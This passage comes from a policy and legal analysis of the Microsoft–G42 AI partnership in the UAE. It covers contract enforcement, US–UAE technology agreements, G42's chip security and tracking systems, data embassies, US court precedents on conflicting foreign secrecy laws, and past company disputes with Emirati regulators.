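Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking the contract and enforce them through arbitration in London. Private arbitrators chosen under the contract, rather than a state's judges, would decide the dispute. More than 170 countries, including the United States and the UAE, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. Microsoft could therefore seize G42's assets in many countries without first winning a case in an Emirati court. The companies have not described any matching penalty that G42 could impose on Microsoft.

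Neither company has published the contract. Outsiders know what subjects it covers, some of G42's duties and the method of enforcement, but not the size of the penalties, which law governs it or how long it lasts. They also do not know what happens if a government orders one of the companies to break it.

The main objection is that a contract binds only the parties that sign it. Whatever Microsoft and G42 have promised each other, an American prosecutor can get a warrant for a ministry's files, and the UAE's State Security Apparatus can question Khazna's staff. Arbitrators in London could order G42 to pay damages, but they could not order Emirati police to leave a data center. G42 might even avoid paying if the Emirati government had ordered it to break the contract, since many commercial contracts excuse a company when the law prevents it from performing.

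Defenders of the agreement can answer that the people who would give such orders helped shape it. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, is also G42's chairman. He would be well placed to stop an Emirati security demand that violated G42's contract, and he would have good reason to, because the company depends on Microsoft's cloud.

That answer is strong for the Emirati side but weak for the American side, where no official holds a comparable position. The federal prosecutor who seeks a warrant did not negotiate with G42, and the judge who signs it does not work for the Commerce Department. Sheikh Tahnoon's influence is also personal, so it could end if he lost his post or changed his mind.

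Microsoft's announcement of the deal contains two promises that could conflict if an American court demanded First Abu Dhabi Bank's records. The companies committed to obeying "U.S. and international" laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Microsoft also said that the bank would get the highest standards of data sovereignty and compliance with Emirati regulations.

### What the governments have agreed

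When Smith gave his interview in 2024, the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on transferring sensitive technology. They announced one, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, in May 2025. The published text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four short paragraphs. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the same text.

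The first paragraph sets up the partnership to increase cooperation on critical technologies and protect them "based on a set of joint commitments". In the second, the United States agrees to make technology cooperation easier, including through a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that meets "robust US security standards". The third covers Emirati investment in the United States. The fourth provides for a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress.

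The text does not list the joint commitments or define the security standards. It also has no provisions on court orders, police searches, government access to data, foreign inspectors or dispute settlement. It reads like a political statement rather than a treaty. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the announcement, noted that nobody outside the negotiations knew what security information Washington would receive, what say it would have over the chips' use, or how it could punish violations.

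The governments have kept talking, and an interagency working group met on 26 March 2026. According to the State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), Washington promised continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance", and the two sides agreed to more technical talks on export controls and investment screening.

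The UAE also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to protect technology supply chains, in January 2026. On 15 November, the UAE, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration under the initiative. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and proposes five working groups, including one on policy frameworks and one on security hubs. Agreeing on what to protect does not determine whose order an operator must obey, though one of the groups could take up that question.

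Supporters can reply that close partners often settle disputes by talking, without detailed legal rules. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about various transactions involving China, as Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Helberg was defending his own government's policy, but G42's break with its Chinese partners supports his claim. In both cases, however, Washington asked and the Emirati side gave way, so neither shows what would happen if the UAE asked Washington to drop a warrant.

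### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps regulated American chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of physical, technical and staffing controls that it says it developed under the guidance of both governments. The controls follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security measures that US federal agencies use. They limit who can enter the site or log in to the machines. They also include staff screening, continuous activity records and the separation of regulated equipment from everything else.

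Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes how this works inside the buildings. G42 physically separates the computing equipment from the cameras and cooling systems, so that an intruder who hacks a cooling unit cannot reach the servers from there. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the data centers. Sensors and software monitor computing activity for unusual changes, which might indicate that a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

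In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that approved Emirati organizations acquiring American technology would be subject to regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight by both nations' governments". These rules would therefore cover G42, but not necessarily a cloud region that Microsoft runs for itself.

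This system was in use by early 2026. The State Department called it "already operational" in its March statement, which is better evidence than G42's own description because it comes from the government that wanted the controls.

But the system might protect data from the US government as well as from China's. Semafor traces G42's work on secure systems to the CLOUD Act, which the UAE saw as a threat to its control over its own data. If Core42 held the encryption keys to an Emirati agency's files, it could stop both Chinese spies and American prosecutors from reading them. US export officials would welcome the protection against spying, but the Justice Department might object if its prosecutors were shut out.

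### The common operating picture

G42 also announced a system called a "common operating picture" on 23 February 2026. It would give American officials continuous information about where the American AI chips in G42's data centers are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized.

The location checks would confirm that each chip is still where G42 reported it, but G42 did not explain how. Researchers have proposed, for example, measuring how quickly a chip answers signals from trusted servers nearby. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometers of the server.

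The cryptographic tracking would record how customers use the chips, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes. Cryptographic signatures can make it very hard to alter a record later without detection, but they cannot prove that the record was accurate when the system made it, or that the operator recorded every machine in the building.

User verification would check that the people and companies using the clusters are allowed to. The UAE Embassy says the system would screen for those who violate either American or Emirati law. That works well when both laws exclude the same customer, but it leaves open what the system should do about a customer only one excludes.

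Officials and G42 have described the system's progress in different ways. In November 2025 G42 said its new chip approval built on "a common operating picture developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration", though by that phrase G42 may have meant only a shared understanding. Three months later it announced its "intent to develop and implement" the system. The next day Helberg told the House committee that G42 had "agreed to build" it and called the plan a voluntary pilot for a potential model. In March the State Department said G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it.

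According to the embassy's partnership page, which also covers the July export rule, G42 is "piloting" the system. In a mid-2026 article for the UAE Embassy, an Emirati official wrote in the present tense that the system gives American partners continuous visibility over the chips. The State Department's wording deserves the most weight on the system's status in March. For later months, the evidence supports a pilot but not a finished system covering all of G42's chips.

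The pilot's scope may also be narrow. Helberg spoke of clusters "used and owned by G42", which would leave out chips that Microsoft owns. Stargate UAE would only partly fit his description, because G42 probably owns the chips there but OpenAI uses them.

Critics can object that the system is voluntary, so G42 could withdraw at any time. The Emirati government could also tell it to withdraw, and Article 178 of the penal code would give that order some force, because G42's staff probably need their government's permission to send reports to Washington. The embassy's praise for the system suggests that they have this permission, but the government could probably revoke it.

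Supporters have a partial answer, which is that at least some security and reporting became compulsory in November 2025. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to G42's chip approval that month, and G42 said that the Regulated Technology Environment would govern how it used those chips. This answer became much weaker when the July 2026 rule lifted the licence requirement for G42.

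G42 still has a commercial reason to continue, because it wants BIS to extend its approval beyond April 2027. If it left the system and the reports stopped, American officials would know at once that something had changed and could hold back the next shipment. But they could not make G42 turn the system on again, and they would no longer know what the chips already in Abu Dhabi were doing.

### Data embassies

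A data embassy would settle more of the conflict than any of these arrangements. It is a data center, or part of one, that is located in one country but operates under another's law by agreement between the two. If the UAE granted an American site that status, it would be promising not to apply some or all of its own laws there.

Estonia and Luxembourg created the first data embassy through a 2017 agreement, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg so that its government could keep working if an attack disabled its systems at home. The agreement gives the premises protection similar to an embassy's, and Luxembourg's officials generally need Estonia's consent to enter. Monaco also has a data embassy in Luxembourg, but few other states have adopted the idea, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments*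 (2026).

Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the model to private companies. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which the kingdom's communications regulator released in April 2025, would create three kinds of hub.

| Hub | Who could use it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign state, for its own data | That state's law |
| Extended | Private data center operators that have an arrangement with the foreign state | That state's law |
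| Virtual | Customers of a private service provider | The law of a foreign state that the arrangement designates |

A private hub would resemble Estonia's data embassy. A virtual hub would be closer to Microsoft's business, because a cloud company could serve many customers in Saudi Arabia under a foreign law such as America's. But the draft law lets the Saudi Council of Ministers end any of these arrangements to protect the kingdom's security or sovereignty. The special treatment would then continue for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub. That would give a company time to move its data, but not its buildings or power supply. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by January 2026.

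At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, G42 (2026) made its own offer, "Digital Embassies", which would let a foreign government store data or run AI systems on G42's infrastructure under that government's own law. Agreements between governments would settle which law applied. Core42 would then enforce the customer government's rules through Greenshield, a system that controls who can log in, how data moves and what records auditors can see. The UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology endorsed the plan, so at least part of the Emirati government accepts in principle that foreign law could govern data in the country.

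None of this is known to cover the American sites. Just Security wrote in 2025 that some commentators had proposed data embassies under American jurisdiction, but that it was unknown whether US officials had adopted the idea. The published framework does not mention it, and G42 offers its version to governments that want to store their own data, not to American companies serving the local market. Unless an unpublished agreement says otherwise, Emirati law applies in full at these sites.

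The UAE would also have good reason to refuse. Estonia's data embassy keeps Estonian data under Estonian law, but much of the data in Microsoft's Emirati data centers belongs to Emirati ministries, banks and companies. Turning those buildings into American data embassies would put the UAE's own files under American law. The idea makes more sense for a separate cluster serving only American customers.

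G42's plan could add a third state to the conflict. Suppose Kenya stored its tax records in Abu Dhabi under a digital embassy agreement, on servers that Microsoft ran. This is a realistic example, since G42 says its partnership with Microsoft supports the plan. The UAE would have promised Kenya not to take the records, but the United States would have made no promise, and an American court could still order Microsoft to produce the records if Microsoft controlled them. Kenya would also need a promise from the United States, or encryption keys that Microsoft could not use.

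### Conflicts the agreements leave open

The table applies the known terms to six possible disputes.

| Dispute | Most relevant known term | Would it settle the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese firm wants to train a model with Microsoft's technology at G42 | The IGAA forbids it | Probably, since both governments want the same result |
| Washington blacklists one of G42's Emirati customers | G42's policy of avoiding listed parties | Probably, unless G42 changes its policy |
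| A US court orders Microsoft to produce an Abu Dhabi agency's files | Data protection is a subject of the IGAA | Unknown; no published term covers court orders |
| Emirati security officials demand an American customer's records | Data protection is a subject of the IGAA | Unknown; no published term covers such demands |
| Washington tells an operator to switch off a cluster | None | No |
| An international agency asks to inspect a site | Audits and oversight by the two governments | No, because the known terms give other countries no role |

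The agreements are strongest on the disputes the two governments had in mind when they negotiated, which were mostly about China. Those may also be the most likely disputes, and preventing them is an achievement, but it does not mean the governments have agreed about the others.

The unpublished terms might cover some of the gaps, but outsiders cannot check. Members of Congress complained about this in 2024. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing and that he doubted the safeguards against Chinese espionage. The House Select Committee on the CCP called for both Congress and the executive branch to vet the deal.

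There are reasonable arguments for secrecy. Publishing a detailed security plan would help anyone trying to break in, and companies rarely publish contracts of this kind. Officials of both governments took part in the consultations and should know the important terms. Audits can also reassure them that G42 is following the rules, even if nobody else sees the results.

But some of the understandings in 2024 were loose, and officials leave. Smith told Reuters that the provisions for Commerce Department approval were "informal", and that it was clear whether Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, approved of something. She left office in January 2025. Just Security questioned whether the quickly negotiated deals of May 2025 could survive a change of party control in Washington. Written terms outlast a good working relationship only if the next officials know about them and consider themselves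 bound.

Secrecy also limits who can rely on the agreements. An Emirati bank cannot tell whether Microsoft has promised to challenge an American warrant for the bank's records, and an American customer cannot tell whether G42 must warn Microsoft about an Emirati security demand. The companies could publish any clause on conflicting government orders without revealing camera locations or how the encryption works.

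## Would a US court excuse an operator caught between two laws?

An operator that could go to prison in the UAE for obeying an American order can ask a US judge for relief at two points. Before the judge orders it to produce data, it can argue that comity, the respect a court gives to another country's law, requires the judge to cancel or narrow the demand. If it loses and refuses to comply, it can plead foreign compulsion, arguing that another government's law left it no lawful way to obey, and ask the judge to excuse it or reduce the punishment. American judges usually reject both arguments. Inside Privacy (2019), a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, describes comity challenges as "uncommon and rarely successful".

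Because the UAE has no CLOUD Act executive agreement, Microsoft would have to rely on judge-made comity. Most of the precedents for it involve banks. Daskal (2018), in *Microsoft Ireland, the CLOUD Act, and International Lawmaking 2.0*, noted that no one had yet raised a comity claim against a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, partly because no provider had said that complying would break a foreign law. Even Microsoft had not claimed that Irish law forbade it to hand over the emails it stored in Dublin.

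### The comity test

The leading precedent arose from a 1980 plane crash in Iowa. Three people sued the manufacturers, two companies owned by the French state, and demanded documents from France. The companies objected that French law forbade them to hand over evidence unless the request went through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty that lets courts in one country ask for help obtaining evidence in another.

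The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Aérospatiale* (1987). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five justices that the treaty is optional, and that American courts have the power to order disclosure even when foreign law forbids it. Judges must still weigh both countries' interests in each case. The other four justices would have required courts to try the treaty first in most cases. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for them, warned that courts are poorly equipped to balance a foreign state's interests against those of the United States.

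The majority took five factors from a draft of the Restatement of Foreign Relations Law. The Restatement is a summary of American law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Many courts add two more factors, hardship and good faith. A federal court in Manhattan applied the test to Russian secrecy law as recently as 2025, in *Schansman v. Sberbank of Russia*.

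A judge considers how much the case depends on the records and how specific the request is. A demand for one account's records over six months is easier to enforce than a demand for everything a company knows about a customer. The judge also asks where the information originated. A foreign origin helps the company but rarely decides the case. Another way to get the records, such as a treaty request, also helps the company if it is likely to work.

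The remaining factor of the original five usually matters most. It weighs the harm to important American interests if the company withholds the records against the harm to the foreign state's interests if the company produces them. Hardship covers the penalties the company and its staff would face abroad. Good faith depends on whether the company has honestly tried to resolve the conflict, such as by asking the foreign government for permission.

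The test favors production partly because the American interest is usually concrete, such as solving a particular crime, while the foreign interest is often a general policy of secrecy. Also, if judges always deferred to foreign bans, any government could shield evidence from American courts by passing a statute. Some governments have passed statutes for that purpose. A report to the French National Assembly recommended France's 1980 law partly because it would give companies "a legal excuse" for refusing American demands.

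### What happened to the banks

In March 1983 a grand jury in Florida subpoenaed the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for financial records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank replied that Bahamian and Cayman secrecy laws forbade it to comply, and a Cayman court ordered it not to. The American judge held the bank in contempt and fined it $25,000 a day. According to *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (Fay, 1984), the fine reached $1,825,000, and the appeals court upheld all of it.

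The foreign authorities gave way at about the time the fine began to accumulate on 14 November. The Bahamian attorney general allowed disclosure three days before that date, and the governor of the Cayman Islands allowed it three days after. The bank's conduct also hurt its case. It had spent months writing letters to the prosecutor, and when it finally sent an inspector to the Bahamas, he immediately found records that the bank had said did not exist.

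The case also bears on informal understandings between Washington and Abu Dhabi. The bank relied on a 1982 "Gentlemen's Agreement", in which Cayman officials set out how the United States should request protected records. The Justice Department had replied that it would try the procedure but might still use American court orders. The appeals court held that the agreement did not excuse the bank. To use such an understanding as a defense, an operator in Abu Dhabi would need a clear American promise not to use those orders, and the published US–UAE framework contains none.

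In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld contempt findings against three Chinese banks. Bloomberg Law's *Contempt Against Chinese Banks in N.K. Sanctions Case Is Upheld* (2019) reports that the banks appear to be China Merchants Bank, Bank of Communications and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. American investigators wanted records of a Chinese company that they believed had moved money for North Korea's nuclear program. Nobody accused the banks of a crime. Chinese law required the United States to seek the records through the two countries' legal assistance agreement, and the US government conceded that the banks would break Chinese law by complying with its subpoenas.

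China's justice ministry wrote to the trial judge promising to process a request promptly. But the United States had sent China 50 requests for bank records over the previous decade. It had received no relevant records in 35 of those cases and found most of the other responses late or inadequate. The judge ordered the banks to produce the records, then held each one in contempt and fined it $50,000 a day, though she suspended the fines during an expedited appeal. The appeals court upheld her rulings but called the decision to enforce the subpoenas "a hard call".

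In 1987, the same appeals court had excused a bank that belonged to a foreign government and could not obey the American order without breaking a third country's law on that country's soil. The 2019 judges distinguished the cases mainly because investigating North Korean nuclear financing mattered more than an ordinary criminal investigation and because the US government had no good alternative source. An operator in Abu Dhabi would want its case to resemble the 1987 one, but Microsoft, for example, would face two further difficulties. It is an American company and would be under orders from its own government, and it could leave the UAE, whereas a Chinese bank cannot leave China.

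An American bank made a similar argument and lost in *United States v. First Nat. City Bank* (1968). The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $2,000 daily fine against the bank and a 60-day jail sentence for one of its officers because the bank had not produced records held in Germany. But the trial judge had found that the bank faced no criminal penalty under German law. Microsoft's staff would have a stronger argument, since they could be imprisoned under Emirati law.

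### Foreign compulsion as an excuse

In a 1958 case, the Supreme Court gave some protection to companies that cannot comply with a court order because foreign law forbids it. Swiss law had prevented a Swiss holding company from producing bank records, and a lower court had dismissed its lawsuit as punishment. The justices held that dismissal was too severe because the company had tried in good faith to comply. The current Restatement, from 2018, allows but does not require a judge to excuse a violation or reduce the penalty if foreign law compelled the violation, the company would probably suffer severe punishment abroad, and it acted in good faith to avoid the conflict.

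Arab Bank, based in Jordan, tested the limits of this protection. In 2004, American victims of attacks in Israel, Gaza and the West Bank, and their relatives, sued it for allegedly serving terrorist organizations. They asked for account records, most of which were in Jordan, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. The bank asked the authorities there for permission to disclose the records, but they refused.

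Gershon (2010), in *Linde v. Arab Bank, PLC*, punished the bank for withholding records, though not with a fine. She decided to tell the jury that it could infer from the missing records that the bank had knowingly and purposefully served terrorists. She also barred the bank from offering evidence about its state of mind that the records might have confirmed or refuted. She thought foreign prosecution was unlikely because nobody had prosecuted the bank for earlier disclosures to American agencies.

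The bank then asked the court to instruct the jury that it was not liable on one claim if foreign law had compelled its conduct. The court refused in May 2013, according to Orrick's *New York Federal Court Rejects Evidence Regarding Foreign Bank Privacy Laws* (2013), and did not let the bank tell the jury about the secrecy laws.

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2014) argued that the courts had given too little weight to foreign secrecy laws and to the US interest in foreign cooperation. It also objected to using the bank's earlier disclosures to American agencies as evidence against the bank. But it advised the Supreme Court not to intervene at that stage, and the Court declined the case on 30 June 2014, as SCOTUSblog's *Arab Bank v. Linde* records. A jury found the bank liable that September, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2018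 because of an error in the jury instructions on terrorism.

The US government might support an American operator in the same way if a private company sued for an Emirati ministry's records. It is much less likely to support an operator resisting a criminal warrant, because the Justice Department would itself be demanding the data.

### A judge who weighed Emirati secrecy law

Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan has ruled both ways on Emirati secrecy law. Motorola was trying to collect more than $2 billion from the Uzans, a Turkish family that had defrauded it, and wanted records from foreign branches of several banks, including Standard Chartered's in the UAE. In *Motorola Credit Corp. v. Uzan*, Rakoff (2013) excused Standard Chartered. The bank's expert said that Emirati law punished disclosing customers' secrets with up to a year in jail, and that the central bank could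 revoke the bank's local licence. Rakoff found that only the specificity of Motorola's request and the lack of good alternatives favored disclosure.

Sixteen months later, in *Motorola Corporation, et al v. Uzan, et al*, Rakoff (2014) reversed that decision. He reasoned that a country that truly values its secrecy law will prosecute people for breaking it. The banks could not name anyone the UAE had prosecuted for obeying a foreign court, so he ordered them to produce the Emirati records. He did the same for the French and Jordanian records. He left the Swiss records protected because Switzerland had brought 28 prosecutions between 1987 and 1996 and had sent a former bank employee to prison in 2013.

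By that test, an operator needs evidence that the UAE punishes people who obey foreign courts, such as cases in which other companies' staff went to prison for doing so.

Rakoff's decision does not bind other judges, and it concerned private bank records. The UAE has a stronger interest in its own ministries' files, and the minimum sentence for disclosing confidential government data is now seven years. Only public prosecutors can bring criminal cases in the UAE, according to Chambers' *International Fraud & Asset Tracing 2024* (2024), so they could make the threat of prosecution more credible by telling the American judge directly that they would charge the operator's staff. The Chinese ministry's warnings did not get the three banks excused, but a specific threat from prosecutors with a record of carrying out such threats would be harder to dismiss.

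American prosecutors might point out that Emirati secrecy rules are not absolute. In a September 2024 judgment published by BAILII, a legal database, the Abu Dhabi Global Market court ordered the production of documents despite an objection that Emirati legislation prohibited it. The UAE could reply that its own courts, unlike foreign ones, may lift those rules.

### A US warrant for a ministry's usage logs

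Suppose federal investigators suspect that someone in an Emirati ministry is letting a blacklisted Chinese laboratory train AI models through the ministry's Azure account. They want six months of usage logs, which Microsoft keeps in Abu Dhabi. An ordinary court order would be enough for logs, but they get a warrant so that they can ask for stored files later if the logs support their suspicion. (They would need to extend the warrant to cover the files.)

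Prosecutors give a judge a sworn statement showing probable cause, and the judge signs the warrant and forbids Microsoft to tell the ministry. Microsoft preserves the logs and asks prosecutors to use a treaty request instead, but they refuse. Microsoft files a motion to quash based on comity, with a statement from an Emirati lawyer about the criminal law. It also asks the judge to relax the secrecy order so that it can seek the ministry's permission. Prosecutors might argue that the motion is premature, because Daskal thought it was unsettled whether a provider could raise comity at this stage or had to wait for contempt proceedings.

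The judge would first ask whether the two laws conflict. The cybercrime law protects nonpublic data that belongs to a government entity, but Microsoft creates the logs, so it may own them. If it does, the law's seven-year minimum sentence might not apply. Microsoft could still cite Article 178 of the penal code, on collecting information for a foreign state, which applies whoever owns the information. A letter from Emirati prosecutors confirming that reading of Article 178 would help Microsoft. If the judge finds a conflict, the judge would probably weigh the factors as follows.

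| Factor | Microsoft's best argument | Prosecutors' best argument | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Other evidence may identify the laboratory | Only the logs show who used the chips and when | Prosecutors |
| Specificity | The logs may reveal unrelated ministry work | The warrant covers one account for six months | Prosecutors |
| Origin | The logs come from servers in Abu Dhabi | Microsoft may also keep copies in the United States | Microsoft |
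| Alternatives | The UAE may answer a treaty request | A request could alert the suspects | Depends on the UAE's past cooperation |
| National interests | A state should control its own records | The logs may show that China is evading export controls | Prosecutors, though less clearly than in the bank cases |
| Hardship | Staff could face years in prison | Microsoft cannot name a similar prosecution | Microsoft, slightly |
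| Good faith | Microsoft preserved the logs and sought permission | Little, if Microsoft acted promptly | Microsoft |

The judge would probably order Microsoft to produce the logs, perhaps after giving it a few weeks to ask the ministry. She might also limit who could see them. If investigators were looking into a minor fraud and the UAE had a good record of answering treaty requests, she might make them try a request first.

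If Microsoft still refused, it would face contempt. A fine at the rate set in the Chinese banks' case would come to about $18 million over a year, which Microsoft could afford, but the judge could increase it. Microsoft would most likely appeal, lose and comply.

Complying with the American order could still lead to prosecution in the UAE. The American judge's view that prosecution is unlikely does not bind Emirati prosecutors, and they would learn about the disclosure if the logs became evidence at a public trial. The local company would risk only a modest fine, but anyone who helped could face years in prison under Article 178, and possibly under the provision on government data. Microsoft could reduce the risk by having only staff in the United States handle the logs.

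### An Emirati order for an American customer's files

Now suppose Emirati prosecutors are investigating a fraud and order Microsoft's local company to hand over an American customer's files and usage logs from the same site. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025) describes the Emirati police's powers to gather evidence as broad. In civil cases, Emirati courts can also join a third party to the proceedings and order it to produce documents under its control, a standard that resembles the American test.

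The US Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to foreign governments, even when a government is investigating its own citizens for a local crime. The customer's stored files would normally count as contents, but the usage logs would not. The act lets providers give such logs to foreign governments, because its restriction on disclosing them to governments covers only American ones. Microsoft could therefore hand over the American customer's logs without breaking the act, although it could face years in an Emirati court over the ministry's logs.

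Courts have not settled whether the ban on disclosing contents covers data stored abroad. The CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad does not mention providers' duty to withhold data. In the Microsoft Ireland case, the appeals court reasoned that the customer's privacy would be invaded in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the emails, and that the Stored Communications Act did not apply there. If a court applied the same reasoning to the ban, the act would not protect an American customer's files in Abu Dhabi. The Microsoft decision is no longer binding, but its reasoning could still persuade a judge.

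The answer may depend on who hands over the data. If an engineer near Seattle copied the files and sent them to Emirati police, an American judge could treat this as a disclosure in the United States and apply the ban. The customer would have a weaker case if an employee of Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary copied the files on site and gave them to an officer there.

Even if the ban applies, the penalties would give Microsoft more reason to obey the Emirati order than to refuse it. If Microsoft obeyed, the customer could sue it for damages, but breaking this part of the act is not a crime. Employees in Abu Dhabi who obstructed the investigation could face arrest, and an Emirati judge would probably not accept American law as an excuse.

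Microsoft's best answer would be to ask the prosecutors to send their request through the US government. They have done so before. In a court application, the U.S. government (2021) sought evidence for Dubai prosecutors in a money-laundering investigation after the UAE's justice ministry asked for help on the basis of comity and reciprocity. But Daskal cites a 2013 review that found such requests to the United States took about ten months on average, and prosecutors with an urgent case and access to Microsoft's local staff might not wait.

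### What a promise to fight can achieve

Microsoft promised in 2020 to challenge every government demand for a business or public-sector customer's data where it had a lawful basis, and Amazon made a similar promise in 2021. According to Balsillie Papers, Microsoft went further in Canada in December 2025, pledging to challenge American orders that are overbroad, unlawful or in conflict with Canadian law, and to resist attempts to cut off cloud services to the Canadian government. Microsoft has not announced an equivalent pledge for the UAE, though its 2020 promise was not limited to one country.

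A promise of this kind can help the customer, who may not know about the warrant. If Microsoft does not object, probably nobody will. A challenge can delay disclosure, narrow the demand and give the two governments time to negotiate. It might also persuade the judge to let Microsoft tell the customer. The customer could sue if Microsoft put the promise in its contract and then handed over the data without challenging the warrant, but probably not if Microsoft challenged it and lost.

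The promise cannot change how the judge weighs the factors, and contesting the order badly can make the result worse for the operator. The Bank of Nova Scotia lost partly because it had argued for months without searching its branches properly, and the courts counted years of delay against Arab Bank. An operator that means to keep its promise should find and preserve the records at once, ask the UAE for permission as soon as the judge allows it, and contest the order while it does both.

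## What companies did when two governments disagreed

Companies that ran out of legal arguments have either obeyed one government and risked punishment by the other, or changed their business to remove the conflict. Two well-documented disputes happened in the UAE, and in each an Emirati regulator acted without first going to court.

### BlackBerry and the Emirati regulator

In 2010 about 500,000 people in the UAE used BlackBerry phones. The phones' Canadian maker, Research In Motion (RIM), carried their encrypted messages through its own servers in North America, which made the messages hard for Emirati police to read, according to eWeek's *BlackBerry Ban Averted as RIM, UAE Strike Deal on Encryption*. On 25 July the telecoms regulator complained that BlackBerry was the only device in the country that immediately sent its data abroad, where a foreign company managed it. Two days later it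 said it had no plans to stop the service. On 1 August the regulator announced it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October. Gulf News' *A brief timeline of the popular Blackberry service in the UAE* records all three statements.

The regulator objected that some BlackBerry services "allow users to act without any legal accountability", in a statement quoted in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *UAE to suspend BlackBerry functionality* (2010). RUSI's *Controlling cyberspace* (2010) traces the dispute to Emirati rules from 2007 that RIM, BlackBerry's maker, did not follow. According to The Express Tribune (2010), the UAE wanted RIM to put encrypted servers in the country so that the government could access email and other data, as it said the United States and Russia already could.

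The regulator could punish RIM without reaching its servers or bank accounts, because every BlackBerry in the country depended on an Emirati carrier and the regulator could order the carriers to block the service. The US State Department gave RIM some diplomatic support by criticizing the planned ban, but neither the American nor the Canadian government is known to have ordered RIM to refuse the Emirati order.

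Emirati officials insisted in early October that the ban would go ahead. On 8 October, three days before the deadline, the regulator announced that BlackBerry now complied with Emirati rules and that the service would continue. The regulator praised RIM's "positive engagement and collaboration" in its statement, published in Emirates News Agency (WAM)'s *All Blackberry services in the UAE to continue to operate as normal* (2010). Associated Press' *UAE, BlackBerry resolve dispute, averting ban* (2010) reported that the wording suggested a permanent reprieve.

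Neither side published the terms. GigaLaw's *BlackBerry now compliant with UAE laws* (2010), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, quotes the government as saying that a compliant "solution" had been "applied", which suggests a technical change. RIM said only that it could not discuss confidential regulatory matters. RIM might have put a server in the UAE, given the authorities some other way to read messages, or persuaded the regulator to accept less than it had demanded. Tony Cripps, a telecoms analyst quoted by Connectivity Business News, thought it was unclear what had changed.

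RIM's similar dispute in India suggests what it may have conceded in the UAE. In January 2011, under threat of a ban, RIM gave Indian carriers a way to intercept consumers' messages. It said it could not do the same for corporate email because each corporate customer held its own keys. If the Emirati settlement resembled the Indian one, RIM gave access to the messages it could read but not to the rest. An operator in Abu Dhabi could likewise give access only to the data it could decrypt.

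Amazon faced a smaller demand in 2022. The New York Times reported in June of that year that the Emirati government had threatened the company with penalties over products for gay and transgender people. Amazon removed some products from its Emirati site and blocked results for more than 150 search terms. It said it had to follow the laws of the countries where it operated. No American law required Amazon to show those results, so obeying the UAE led to little more than criticism at home.

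### Standard Chartered and the frozen $30 million

Standard Chartered, a British bank, faced conflicting demands. In February 2013, while Motorola was trying to collect its judgment against the Uzan family, Judge Jed Rakoff issued an order requiring anyone served with it to freeze property belonging to the Uzans or their agents. Motorola served the order on Standard Chartered's New York branch. According to Rakoff, a worldwide search found 21 million Jordanian dinars, about $30 million, that Jordan Dubai Islamic Bank had placed with Standard Chartered in the UAE. The court's order listed Jordan Dubai Islamic Bank as a proxy for the Uzans, so Standard Chartered froze the money on 26 April.

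The first repayments fell due on 8 and 9 May, and Standard Chartered refused to make them. Jordan's central bank seized documents from the office of Standard Chartered's local chief executive. The UAE central bank simply took the money from Standard Chartered's account with it. The New York Court of Appeals' *Motorola Credit Corp. v. Standard Chartered Bank* (2014) puts the sum at about $30 million, and Rakoff found that it equaled the full amount of the frozen assets. The regulators' reasoning was that a bank could not refuse to repay Emirati deposits because of a foreign court's order, according to Jones Day's *New York Puts Assets in Foreign Bank Branches Beyond the Reach* (2014). (Jones Day represented Jordan's central bank in the case.)

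Standard Chartered had paid once against its will, and might have to pay again if an American court awarded the frozen money to Motorola. It asked Rakoff for relief. On 30 May he agreed that Motorola could not make the bank freeze assets abroad, but he left the freeze in place while Motorola appealed.

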